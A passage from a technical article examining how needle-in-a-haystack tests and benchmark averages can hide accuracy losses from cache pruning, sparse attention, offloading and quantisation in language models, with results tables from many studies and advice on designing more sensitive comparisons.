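| All 13 tasks | 63.5% | 61.0% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

Practice changed which tasks could reveal a loss. Without practice, both models scored at the floor on common-word extraction, so that task couldn't show a difference between them, but the retrieval tasks did. After practice, both models scored at the ceiling on retrieval, while their common-word extraction scores had risen off the floor and differed by 14 points. A developer who then tested only retrieval would have concluded that practice had eliminated the loss.

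The loss on common words is also more consistent than the multi-query result. After practice, the self-pruned model scored lower at all four lengths tested, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, even though it kept more of the cache for this task than for the needles (about 21% of the older entries against 14%). Pruning can easily hurt this task because it depends on many words, each with a small effect on the count.

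The average over all 13 tasks fell by only 0.4 points, which nearly conceals this loss. Retrieval scores, which could hardly change, make up more than 60% of the average, and gains on variable tracking and question answering offset most of the remaining drop. If those gains are real, the self-pruned model is better than the baseline at some tasks and worse at others. Removing irrelevant entries may help it follow a chain of variables, just as deleting filler can increase the attention on a needle. But one training run per version is too few to be sure.

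An alternative version of the method used yes-or-no gates throughout this stage of training. When Szilvasy and colleagues tested it on retrieval from a haystack made entirely of decoys, it fell further behind the baseline as length grew. It scored 94.2% against the baseline's 96.4% at 4,000 tokens, and 67.0% against 85.6% at 8,000. The gap widened partly because the scores were further from the 100% ceiling, but the loss in ability, measured in log-odds, also roughly doubled, from 0.5 to 1.1. The average on short benchmarks was less than a point lower, at 53.5% against 54.4%.

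Training a model on a needle test can also make its score a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) made attention more efficient by keeping only the few largest numbers in each query and key. They trained small models from scratch to find a needle in a haystack made of the character "#". A model that kept two of the 64 numbers in each query and key found the needle 95% to 98% of the time at lengths up to 8,000 tokens, slightly more often than the model with full attention.

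In a separate experiment with models of the same size trained on web text, perplexity rose from 17.29 to 18.27, even with eight numbers kept instead of two. The needle result shows that a model using the method can learn to find a conspicuous item if trained to do so, but it can't show that a general-purpose model would keep its capacity, especially since the two results came from different models.

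### Memories that fail the needle test

Some designs abandon the growing cache, and for many of them even the plain needle test is hard. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses sliding-window attention and keeps learning as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, the model adjusts some of its parameters to predict the text better. Those parameters retain information from earlier in the document, and their number stays fixed however long the document is.

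This worked very well by the usual measure of language modelling. The 3-billion-parameter model predicted the text of books slightly better than a matched model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed 128,000-token inputs 2.7 times as fast. But it failed almost completely on the simplest needle task. The table includes two other designs from the same experiment.

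| Text length | Share of text inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Sliding window only | Window plus learning while reading | Five window layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% | 93% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% | 88% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% | 69% |
| 128,000 | 6.3% | 99% | 7% | 6% | 21% |

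The model that learns while reading has scores that closely follow the share of the text inside its window, as we would expect if it found the needle whenever it was in the last 8,000 tokens and almost never otherwise. The learned memory improved predictions but apparently didn't help with exact retrieval.

Here the easy test was average prediction error, and the needle test revealed the loss. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as the needle. A sentence about sandwiches does little to help a model predict the rest of an essay on startups. With full attention, the model can still select from the stored text, and the sentence is easy to pick out because it is out of place. A model that has to decide in advance what to remember is more likely to drop it for the same reason.

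Tandon and colleagues don't regard this as a simple failure, because they wanted the model to use long text without recalling every detail. They compare this to a student who forgets a lecturer's exact words but keeps the understanding. That may suit someone who wants a novel continued in the same style, but it would not suit someone who wants to know the notice period in a contract.

The design in the table's last column kept full attention in one layer out of six, but its score still dropped to 21% at 128,000 tokens. Such hybrids don't always fail, though. MiniMax's far larger one scored 93% on a harder retrieval task at the same length, whereas the models in this experiment were small and had only brief training on long text.

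### Differences among needle tests

The easiest needle tests can miss a loss that slightly harder ones reveal. In *Gated Slot Attention-2*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared models of about 1.3 billion parameters trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table shows an ordinary Transformer, which has full attention, and three models with a fixed-size memory. The needle scores are for texts of 4,000 tokens, and the commonsense column averages nine short tests.

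| Model | Commonsense | Number in repetitive filler | Number in essays | Number among decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 51.9% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 52.3% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 16.6% |
| Gated Slot Attention-2 | 54.1% | 99.6% | 70.4% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 51.8% | 41.6% | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Commonsense questions alone would have shown no loss in any of the three. A needle test in repetitive filler would have shown a loss in Mamba-2 but not in the other two. When the same kind of needle was hidden in real prose, those two scored 24 and 44 points below the Transformer.

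The way these models write to memory suggests a reason. In simple linear attention, repeated filler accumulates in the store. Kimi Delta Attention and Gated Slot Attention-2 build on the delta rule, which first checks what the store already returns for a key and then writes only the correction. In its basic form, with S as the store, k as the key, v as the value and β as the strength of the update, the rule is

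new S = S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

If a repeated sentence produces a key whose value is already in the store, the delta rule's correction, v − S k, is close to zero and the store barely changes. Repetitive filler therefore takes up little room, while essays keep adding new material that competes with the needle. This can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of Mamba-3, which does not use the delta rule, also scored 82% and 98% in repetitive filler.

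Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, developed Kimi Delta Attention. Its Kimi Linear model combines Kimi Delta Attention layers with attention layers, so the 50.2% is not that model's score. The figure suggests how much exact retrieval the attention layers may have to do when the fixed-size memory can't.

Li and colleagues also tested versions with layers of sliding-window attention, each covering 2,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the Kimi version found 99.8% of the needles in repetitive filler. At 4,000 tokens, it found only 53.2%, while the version without the window found them all. As in the experiment by Tandon and colleagues, the score is close to the share of the text that fits in the window. The model may have learned to rely on the window instead of its long-term memory for exact details.

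A test with shorter texts would have given the opposite impression. On six practical retrieval tasks with inputs cut to 2,000 tokens, the windowed Kimi version averaged 35.7% and the Transformer 34.4%. Both scores are far below 100%, but Li and colleagues point out that most of the relevant evidence was directly visible within the window. A test of what a model retains from beyond its window needs text longer than the window, however difficult the questions are.

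Developers can also convert an existing model to linear attention with relatively little extra training. One method, LoLCATs, uses about 40 million tokens. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues report that a Llama-3.1-8B converted this way averaged 70.3% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the original. At 4,000 tokens, a converted model with a 128-token window found between 0% and 4.2% of the needles, depending on the task. The original model found 9% to 17% when the researchers restricted its attention to a window of the same size without any extra training. A basic needle test would have revealed the converted model's problem.

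### Comparing finished commercial models

Most users of models such as DeepSeek-V4 see only the released model, with no matched full-attention version to compare it with. According to Szilvasy and colleagues, one of DeepSeek-V4's attention mechanisms compresses blocks of the cache and retrieves only some of them, while another attends to everything in a more heavily compressed form. On the ATLAS benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell further behind GPT-5.5 when the maximum length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million.

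Compressed attention may not explain the wider gap, because the two companies also used different training data, model sizes and methods, any of which could affect how well a model handles long text. The MiniMax and Meta experiments are smaller in scope but more informative, because the two versions in each comparison had much more in common. Isolating the effect of DeepSeek's design would require training a version with full attention on the same data and testing both versions on tasks where neither scores close to 0% or 100%.

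## What did easy tests miss when a finished model's memory was cut?

Cutting a finished model's memory allows a cleaner comparison than redesigning the memory in training. The parameters stay the same, so chance variation between training runs can't explain a difference in scores, and researchers can test both versions on the same questions. These experiments also take little enough compute to repeat across many models and settings. In several of them, a setting that hardly affected scores on easy tasks greatly lowered scores on harder ones, though a few methods stayed close to the full cache's scores even on hard tasks.

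### Skipping most of the links

Nawrot and colleagues ran one of the largest of these experiments. They applied six methods to nine models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Three methods skip links between tokens while the model reads the prompt, and the other three limit what it rereads while it writes. They increased the share of skipped links from zero to 95% and tested the models on nine tasks, mostly with texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

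| Kind of task | What the model has to do | When scores fell |
|---|---|---|
| One question (three tasks) | Answer a question about one named document among many | Minimal loss even with 95% of links skipped |
| Several facts (two tasks) | Return four values from a long list of pairs, or answer 16 questions about a story | Substantial loss with 80% to 90% skipped |
| Whole text or chains (four tasks) | For example, find the ten most frequent words, or the item a character acquired just before another | Loss with 50% to 67% skipped, for some methods |

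None of the nine tasks is the basic needle test. The one labeled "NIAH", for needle in a haystack, comes from RULER and asks for four values among many similar pairs, so its falling score doesn't show that a model would miss a single conspicuous sentence. The single-question tasks are closer to the basic test, and models could skip the most links on them before scores fell. A developer who relied on those tasks might keep only one link in 20, although scores on some of the harder tasks already fall when the model keeps one in two.

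Of the methods for reading the prompt, neither Vertical-Slash nor Block-Sparse was best overall. Vertical-Slash selects individual tokens that all later tokens can attend to, which suits the search for a specific fact. Block-Sparse selects different blocks of text for different parts of the input, and it did better on tasks that involve many passages. A test of retrieval alone would therefore favour a method that is worse at combining information.

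Even two retrieval tests can rank the same methods differently. Quest, which selects pages of the cache while the model generates text, did better than an improved version of SnapKV on questions about a story, but worse on RULER's four-value task. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that random strings have keys that are hard to tell apart, especially when a method scores a whole page at once.

Methods could skip a larger share of links in longer texts. When they kept one link in 20, the average score fell by about 33% of its original value at 16,000 tokens, but by only 20% at 64,000. To hold the loss near 20%, a method had to keep about a tenth of the links at 16,000 tokens (roughly 1,600 tokens) and a twentieth at 64,000 (roughly 3,200), so a text four times as long needed about twice the budget. A fixed budget that looked safe at 16,000 tokens could therefore do more damage at 64,000.

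Sparse attention does best when the models being compared use the same computing resources. For Qwen 2.5 at 128,000 tokens, larger models with sparse attention beat smaller ones with full attention. The best combinations of model size and sparsity skipped 80% to 93% of links during reading, and skipping even 95% was worthwhile during writing. This is a good reason to use sparse attention, but the larger models may still have lost some ability, because a model with 72 billion parameters can lose a lot and still beat one with 7 billion.

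The comparison of larger and smaller models also uses the average over all nine tasks, and Nawrot and colleagues warn that such averages hide weaknesses. Someone who needs a model to count or filter items across a long document might be better off with the smaller one. The comparison matches models by operations and memory reads, so the savings in actual time could differ.

### Eleven needles and a page of records

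Offloading should do less damage than eviction because it keeps every cache entry and can fetch any of them later. In *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks*, Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when a task requires many pieces of information. They built a benchmark called Text2JSON, in which models turn ordinary text into structured records, a common commercial use.

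A text might describe a dozen doctors, and the model has to list the details of each one. The benchmark has 500 texts about doctors, films, organisations and products, and each answer contains 3 to 20 records. A language model generated the facts to protect real users' privacy. Answers can earn partial credit. The score is the number of correct items divided by the number of different items in the model's answer and the correct answer combined, so omissions and inventions both lower it.

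The researchers compared Text2JSON with a multi-needle test that hides 11 facts in 128,000 tokens. They also used a LongProc task, in which the model converts a web page into a table, and Loong, whose questions draw on several documents. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B. ShadowKV and ArkVale select groups of neighbouring tokens, while LRQK selects individual tokens from compressed keys. YAKV is the researchers' own method.

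| Method | Eleven needles | Text2JSON | Web page to table | Loong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100.0% | 97.9% | 59.7% | 56.3% |
| ShadowKV | 98.8% | 80.4% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| ArkVale | 99.9% | 46.1% | 14.1% | – |
| LRQK | 99.8% | 95.7% | 31.8% | 55.5% |
| YAKV | 99.8% | 96.7% | 38.0% | 57.6% |

ArkVale missed only one of the 1,100 needles in the multi-needle test, which used 100 texts. On Text2JSON, it scored less than half as high as the baseline. It left out about 54% of the items if all its errors were omissions, or about 37% if it replaced each missing item with a wrong one. Text length can't explain the difference between the two tests, because the Text2JSON texts average only about 20,000 tokens.

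The ceiling effect explains part of what the needle test missed, since the baseline found every needle. But ArkVale also found more needles than ShadowKV while scoring far lower on Text2JSON, and this reversal occurred in all four models tested. It suggests that the two tasks depend on partly different abilities, as did the reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-72B on RULER. A larger needle test would probably still have favoured ArkVale.

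The comparison doesn't establish exactly what makes Text2JSON harder. Bocharnikov and colleagues emphasise how much information the model must look up. But the records also resemble one another, so the model may confuse them, and it has to write a long answer in a strict format. The experiment may also put ArkVale at a disadvantage. The researchers gave every method the same budget for moving data, based on ShadowKV's recommended settings, and ArkVale might do better with a larger one.

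The same 11-needle test was more revealing in a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B found 94.6% of the needles with the full cache, and every offloading method lowered its score by between 1 and 10 points. But a model can be too weak for a test. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.0% on the web-page task even with the full cache, so that task could show almost nothing about the effects of offloading.

### Finding and fixing the fault

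The drop on Text2JSON could mean that some tasks need too much of the cache for offloading to work. To test this, Bocharnikov and colleagues changed parts of ShadowKV one at a time.

They first examined ShadowKV's compressed keys. In each layer, a token's keys across all heads contain 1,024 numbers, which ShadowKV reduces to 160 by describing them as combinations of shared patterns. With this compression, the models performed worse than with full attention even when ShadowKV loaded ten times as many tokens. Without it, they could match full attention, but only by loading 5% to 10% of the text, compared with ShadowKV's default of 1.56%.

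To test whether the tasks needed that many tokens or ShadowKV was choosing the wrong ones, the researchers ran a version that calculated the true attention score of every key and loaded the highest-scoring tokens. This version is too slow for practical use, but it shows how well an ideal selector would do. It matched full attention with far fewer tokens, so ShadowKV was choosing the wrong ones. Its group averages were inaccurate, and so were ArkVale's summaries, which use the range of values in each group. Smaller groups of two to four tokens didn't solve the problem.

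The proposed fix, YAKV (Yet Another KV Offloading), drops the groups and keeps a rough copy of every key on the graphics processor. Selection takes no extra space, because a 16-bit average shared by eight keys uses 2 bits per key for each number, the same as a separate 2-bit copy of each key. When the model needs an entry, YAKV loads a more precise 4-bit version from the computer's main memory.

On Qwen3-30B, YAKV scored 96.7% on Text2JSON, about one point below the full cache, while ShadowKV scored 80.4%. YAKV also generated 1.6 to 5 times as many tokens per second as full attention because more requests fit into memory at once.

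Bocharnikov and colleagues describe the repaired method as near-lossless, which is fair for three of the four tasks on that model. On the fourth, the web-page task, it scored 38.0%, against 59.7% for the full cache. That gap is more than three standard errors with 120 problems, so even a good result on one demanding task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The repair was also less successful on Llama-3.1-8B, where the Text2JSON score fell from 46.8% to 30.6%.

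### The benchmarks that researchers choose

Methods with large losses can seem almost lossless on easy tests. Bocharnikov and colleagues ran ShadowKV's official code and easily reproduced its published near-lossless scores for Llama-3.1-8B on RULER and parts of LongBench. With the same code, the model's score on the easiest level of Loong dropped from 63.2 to 46.2.

They then looked at the evaluations of 15 methods, five each for eviction, sparse attention and offloading. They sorted 14 benchmarks by the average number of separate pieces of text an answer required. The average was below 3 for eight benchmarks, between 3 and 10 for three, and at least 10 for the other three. None of the 15 evaluations used any of the six benchmarks that averaged 3 or more. The offloading evaluations relied mainly on needle tests, RULER and LongBench.

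This is a small sample, and the number of pieces is only a rough guide to difficulty. RULER counts as undemanding on average, although its word-extraction tasks require the whole text. SCBench is in the same group, but SnapKV's score fell almost to zero on its task of finding one random pair among 2,500. Researchers could therefore learn more from some benchmarks they already use if they reported each task separately.

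### Deleting the model's own working

The cache also holds what a model has written so far, and a long calculation may depend on every earlier step. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *KVFundaBench*, a benchmark that tests how eviction affects long answers and abilities such as arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. The table compares Llama-3-8B's results on the benchmark's long arithmetic task with its results on HotpotQA, which come from a separate experiment. In the arithmetic task, the model writes about 4,000 tokens of solutions. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from different documents. StreamingLLM keeps tokens by position, and H2O favours tokens that have received the most attention.

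| Method | HotpotQA, 10% of the cache kept | Long arithmetic, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 45.6 | 46.0 |
| StreamingLLM | 40.3 | 6.3 |
| H2O | 40.8 | 14.8 |

With the full cache, the HotpotQA and arithmetic scores are almost identical and far from either end of the scale, so the ceiling effect can't explain why arithmetic scores fell so much more when the cache was cut. They fell more even though the methods kept a larger share of the cache for arithmetic. H2O lowered ability on the item-response curve by about 0.2 units on HotpotQA and 1.6 on arithmetic, though the conversion is rough because the tasks are scored differently.

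A plausible reason is that the methods keep deleting entries while the model calculates, and losing an intermediate result can make all the later steps wrong. The model may also have learned some HotpotQA answers in training, which would make that task depend less on the cache.

The two methods ranked in the opposite order on a different arithmetic task. With 50 worked examples in the prompt and 10% of the cache kept, StreamingLLM scored 74.3% and H2O 51.3%, compared with 82.4% for the full cache. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the damage to methods that break examples into fragments. Their own method, ShotKV, keeps or deletes whole examples and scored 80.4%. It helped less with the long calculations, scoring 26.8% with a quarter of the cache kept.

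Some kinds of reasoning were less fragile than others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step, solved around 60% of arithmetic problems with a tenth of its cache. The ordinary instruction-trained version fell from about 80% to 50%. Scores on general knowledge and common sense were also more robust, probably because those questions depend less on information in the prompt.

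An experiment on BABILong shows that a question about one fact can expose a loss if it is hard enough. *More Than a Quick Glance* (Sood, Sharma and Agrawal, 2026) compares its own eviction method, LASER-KV, with several others on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions per task. At 16,000 tokens with a compression ratio of one quarter, SnapKV lowered accuracy from 58% to 34% on single-fact questions, but only from 19% to 17% on questions that combine two facts. Accuracy fell further on the single-fact task because its baseline was near the middle of the scale, while the two-fact baseline was already too low to fall much.

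These results are noisy, however. SnapKV appeared to improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 68% to 78%, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. At 64,000 tokens, LASER-KV scored 15 points higher than the full cache on one task and three points lower on another. Larger samples would show whether the gains are real.

### Google's claim of zero loss

In March 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, a quantisation method that randomly rotates the lists of numbers in the cache and then rounds each number. In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) promised "zero accuracy loss". They reported that the method could reduce the cache to 3 bits per number and get perfect results on needle tests with at most a sixth of the memory.

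*TurboQuant* (2025) tested a method of the same name on Llama-3.1-8B, using texts of up to 104,000 tokens. With a quarter of the memory, the method matched the full cache's needle score of 0.997. KIVI, an older form of quantisation, scored 0.981, and SnapKV scored 0.858. Needle tests can therefore identify a poor method, but a score of 0.997 leaves almost no room to detect a small loss.

The paper also reports scores on LongBench, which has more room than the needle test to show a loss. The full cache averaged 50.06, while TurboQuant averaged the same at 3.5 bits and 49.44 at 2.5 bits. These averages can hide larger drops in individual tasks. TurboQuant's summarisation score fell from 26.55 to 24.80 at 2.5 bits, a drop of about 7%. KIVI at 3 bits averaged 48.50, but its score for questions on several documents fell from 45.16 to 37.99.

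Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat later tried TurboQuant on larger models and harder tasks in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. They ran MRCR, OpenAI's retrieval test with near-identical requests, five times. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-30B at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens.

| Cache format | Score |
|---|---|
| Unquantised, 16-bit | 45.8% |
| Standard 8-bit (FP8) | 43.1% |
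| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit keys and values | 42.3% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and 4-bit values | 33.5% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and values | 31.2% |

With both keys and values stored at 3 bits, the model lost nearly a third of its original score, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. That is a loss of about 0.6 units of ability, which would lower a needle score only from 99.7% to about 99.4%.

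Most of the damage came from the keys. Reducing them from 4 bits to 3 lowered the score by nearly nine points, while doing the same to the values lowered it by only about two more. Errors in the keys can direct the model's attention to the wrong passage. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests how large these errors are. For a key of length d, the average squared error in its match with a query, relative to the squared lengths of both, is about

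0.18/d at 3 bits, and 0.047/d at 4 bits

Removing one bit almost doubles the typical error. With 128 numbers per key, that error is about 3.8% of the highest possible attention score at 3 bits and 1.9% at 4 bits. If the highest possible score were 30, the typical errors would be about 1.1 and 0.6 units. A needle that leads the filler by 16 units would still score well above it with either error. But in MRCR, the wanted answer may lead a near-identical one by only a unit or so, and a 3-bit error could reverse their order. These numbers are only an illustration, because a model combines many heads, whose errors may partly cancel out.

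Three-bit keys also damaged long reasoning, even when the prompt was short. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers lost about 20 points on hard mathematics and programming tests, but only about four on the easier MATH500. The much larger MiniMax-M2.7 lost up to about eight points. TurboQuant with 4-bit keys and values lost only one to four points on most benchmarks.

These results are compatible with Google's needle scores, because Kurtić and colleagues used different models and a version of TurboQuant from vLLM, a program for running language models. Google's researchers gave extra bits to the parts of the cache with the largest values, so the two versions may behave differently at the same average precision. Testing the ceiling effect directly would require running the basic needle test and MRCR on the same quantised model. Still, the results show that a claim of zero loss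 based mainly on needle tests and LongBench is too broad.

In a university benchmark, *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, Agrawal and Mayer compared KIVI, TurboQuant, SnapKV and a method that merges similar cache entries, using two small models and six LongBench datasets. The amount of compression was a poor guide to overall performance, which is another reason not to judge methods by how much memory they save. The 4-bit version of KIVI had the most stable quality. The merging method did very well on some question-answering tasks but was unreliable on others.

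### When needle tests expose quantisation

Developers can also quantise the model's parameters, which affects every computation, not just what the model reads from its cache. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five such methods on five Llama and Qwen models, and retrieval tests often revealed the damage.

For English text, Mekala and colleagues used three RULER tasks, in which the model had to pick out one of several facts, copy a long code or return several values. At 8,000 tokens, all the quantised models did about as well as the originals. At 128,000 tokens, the 4-bit methods lost up to 23 percentage points, averaged across models. The researchers suggest that rounding errors in the representation of position accumulate in long texts. A needle test of only 8,000 tokens would have been too short to reveal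 the loss.

The damage varied greatly between models. NF4, a popular 4-bit format, lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points on the multilingual needle benchmark ONERULER, but raised Qwen-2.5-72B's by 0.6 points. The benchmark covers 26 languages and includes texts that contain only decoys, where the model should answer that the fact is missing. Under 4-bit quantisation, losses were generally larger in other languages than in English. A developer who tested one model in English could easily have concluded that the format was safe.

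Harder tasks didn't always show larger losses. On RULER, three of the five methods had their smallest drop on a task other than the easiest of the three. On NoCha, the test from *One Thousand and One Pairs* that uses claims about novels, most losses were small, but the original models got only about 30% of the pairs right, and random guessing would get 25%. Mekala and colleagues attribute the small losses to this floor effect. For these models, a needle test was often more informative than a test based on whole books.

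### Small losses with eight bits

The evidence for 8-bit quantisation is much more favourable, even on hard tasks. Mekala and colleagues found that storing parameters with 8 bits lowered scores by less than one point on average, with no statistically significant difference from the original models on RULER, ONERULER or NoCha. These averages cover five models and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so they are much stronger evidence than a perfect needle score.

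One exception was an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B, which lost 11.1 points on NoCha without a similar decline on the retrieval tests. With 723 pairs of claims, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It may have been caused by the way the researchers converted the model to 8 bits, since they used a modified method after finding that the standard one damaged it. Even so, the result shows why a good average for 8-bit models can't replace a test of the particular model a developer plans to use.

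Quantising the cache to 8 bits also did little damage in the Red Hat experiments. On tests of long reasoning, the 8-bit format kept more than 98% of Qwen3-30B's average accuracy and more than 99% of MiniMax-M2.7's. It halved the cache's memory use and ran about as fast as the unquantised version or faster, whereas TurboQuant cut tokens produced per second by 20% to 34%. On MRCR, the 8-bit cache scored 2.7 points below the unquantised one, which was within the variation between runs. A small loss is still possible, but these tasks could easily have revealed a large one.

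## What must a test look like before "no loss" can be believed?

Replacing a needle test with a harder one is not enough to support a claim of no loss, because hard tests can also miss damage and sometimes show damage that isn't there.

### How harder tests mislead

A damaging method can look harmless on a test where the original model already scores near zero, which is called a floor effect. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) tests a method for extending the reach of already trained models. The method keeps only the most recent text in full view and fetches older passages that contain rare words from the question. On RULER's common-word task at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.7% with this method and 0.6% with full attention, which left almost no room for a loss to show. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 3.8% with the method and 26.6% with full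 attention. Counting words requires the whole text, so the method would probably have hurt Llama too if Llama had been able to do the task with full attention.

Some low scores have little to do with ability. A weak model may fail a demanding task because it can't keep to the required output format, and scoring software can misread even a strong model's answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, dropped a set of mathematics problems from their tests of Llama-3.3-70B because a mismatch in reading the answers gave even the unmodified model a score close to zero. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing the rule that extracts the final answer. Format problems can also exaggerate a loss if a compressed model phrases correct answers in a way that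 the software rejects. Reading a sample of each version's wrong answers is an easy way to check for these problems.

Scores can also mislead when a model has been trained on text that resembles the benchmark. In Meta's experiment, training on RULER-style text closed the gap on retrieval but not on counting words. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes using a suite derived from RULER for both sparse-attention fine-tuning and evaluation, so good scores on those tasks may partly reflect the training.

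*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its method groups tokens with similar keys, and each token attends only to the best-matching groups, which together hold about a sixteenth of the text. A set of typical keys serves as the group centres. The table compares results for Qwen3.5-4B at 512,000 tokens with centres taken from different sources. Both retrieval tasks fill the text with decoys, labelled with words in one task and random codes in the other.

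| Source of the group centres | Retrieval, word labels | Retrieval, code labels | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary text | 12.0% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| RULER's own test prompts | 90.0% | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| The prompt being processed | 95.0% | 92.7% | 57.0% |

The method failed almost completely at retrieval when its centres came from ordinary text. Centres from the benchmark itself restored most of the lost performance, but they would probably work less well on other kinds of text. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting new centres to every prompt.

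An average can also hide losses on individual tasks. Oskin's method averaged 70.8% across the 13 RULER tasks on Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, slightly more than full attention's 69.9%. But it scored 20 points lower than full attention on variable tracking and 19 points lower on one of the question-answering tasks. Gains of 10 to 13 points on several retrieval tasks offset both losses. Oskin reports every task and calls the results mixed, which describes them more fairly than the average alone does.

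### Giving the baseline room to fall

RULER showed large differences between models in 2024, but scores on it are now also nearing the maximum. Even a small model, Qwen3.5-4B with full attention, scored at least 96% on ten of the 13 tasks at 512,000 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found most of the tasks too easy to distinguish between methods at that length, so they concentrated on five: the two decoy-filled retrieval tasks, multi-value retrieval, common-word extraction and HotpotQA. Scores on multi-value retrieval are also at the ceiling, but the researchers kept the task to check that the model could still recover several answers.

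The average over all 13 tasks understated considerable damage. When each token could attend to only 1/32 of the text, the average fell from 91.5% to 87.7%, but retrieval with word labels fell from 99.0% to 76.7%. The three single-needle tasks stayed at 99% or 100%.

Comparisons work best on tasks where the baseline scores near the middle of the scale, because the item-response curve is steepest there. On multiple-choice tests, the bottom of the scale is the score from guessing, not zero. If no existing task fits, a tester can make one harder by adding decoys or lengthening the text until the baseline begins to fail. The next table shows this for Qwen3.5-4B at the one-sixteenth setting.

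| Text length | Word labels: full attention | Word labels: sparse | Code labels: full attention | Code labels: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 91.0% | 100% | 97.7% |
| 512,000 | 99% | 95.0% | 96% | 92.7% |
| 1 million | 89% | 68.0% | 40% | 28.3% |

A tester can then compare the lengths at which the two versions fall below a required accuracy. Suppose a user needs at least 80% accuracy on retrieval with word labels. The sparse version drops below that somewhere between 512,000 and a million tokens, while full attention is still above it at a million. A difference in usable length matters more to most users than a difference in percentage points, and the ceiling on scores doesn't shrink it. Locating that length accurately would take more lengths and more questions, since the sparse version did worse at 256,000 tokens than at 512,000.

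Longer versions of a task can differ from shorter ones in more than length. The generator for one of RULER's question-answering tasks fills longer texts by repeating the paragraph that contains the answer, about two and a half times at 512,000 tokens and five times at a million. The generator for multi-value retrieval runs out of material at about 647,000 tokens, so the "million-token" scores of 100% come from much shorter texts.

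Testing a more severe version of the compute-saving change than the one planned also helps. On the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, retrieval with code labels at 512,000 tokens scored 98.7% when each token could attend to 1/16 of the text, 80.0% at 1/32 and 25.0% at 1/64. The first score alone looks almost perfect, but the other two show that a steep drop is close, which matters if real documents are a little harder than the test.

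### Counting the answers that change

Both versions of the model should answer the same questions with the same prompt wording, so the tester can see which answers changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantised models with the originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the originals', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

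Dutta and colleagues explain why gains can balance losses, even though one would expect a random disturbance to spoil more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. A small disturbance can change the model's answer when it only narrowly prefers one option over the next, and such narrow preferences are more common when the model is wrong. On one test of exam questions, a 4-bit format changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

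Singh found the same cancellation among 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those, some answers had changed.

Dutta and colleagues treat changed answers as a sign of damage in their own right, and they found that models with many changed answers did worse in open-ended conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that answers change even when nobody has altered the model. Rerunning Llama-3.1-8B changed 1.3% of its answers, and moving it to different hardware changed 2.7%, because tiny rounding differences can alter a long output. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, a different random starting point for the grouping changed up to 8% of the answers on a retrieval task, while the score moved by only a point or two. A tester should therefore rerun the baseline to learn how many answers change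 without compression, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does for a small decision-making model.

The direction of the changes distinguishes a loss from noise. If a compute-saving change does no harm, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kübler and colleagues count the answers that went from right to wrong and calculate the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each changed answer, would give at least that many heads. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947).

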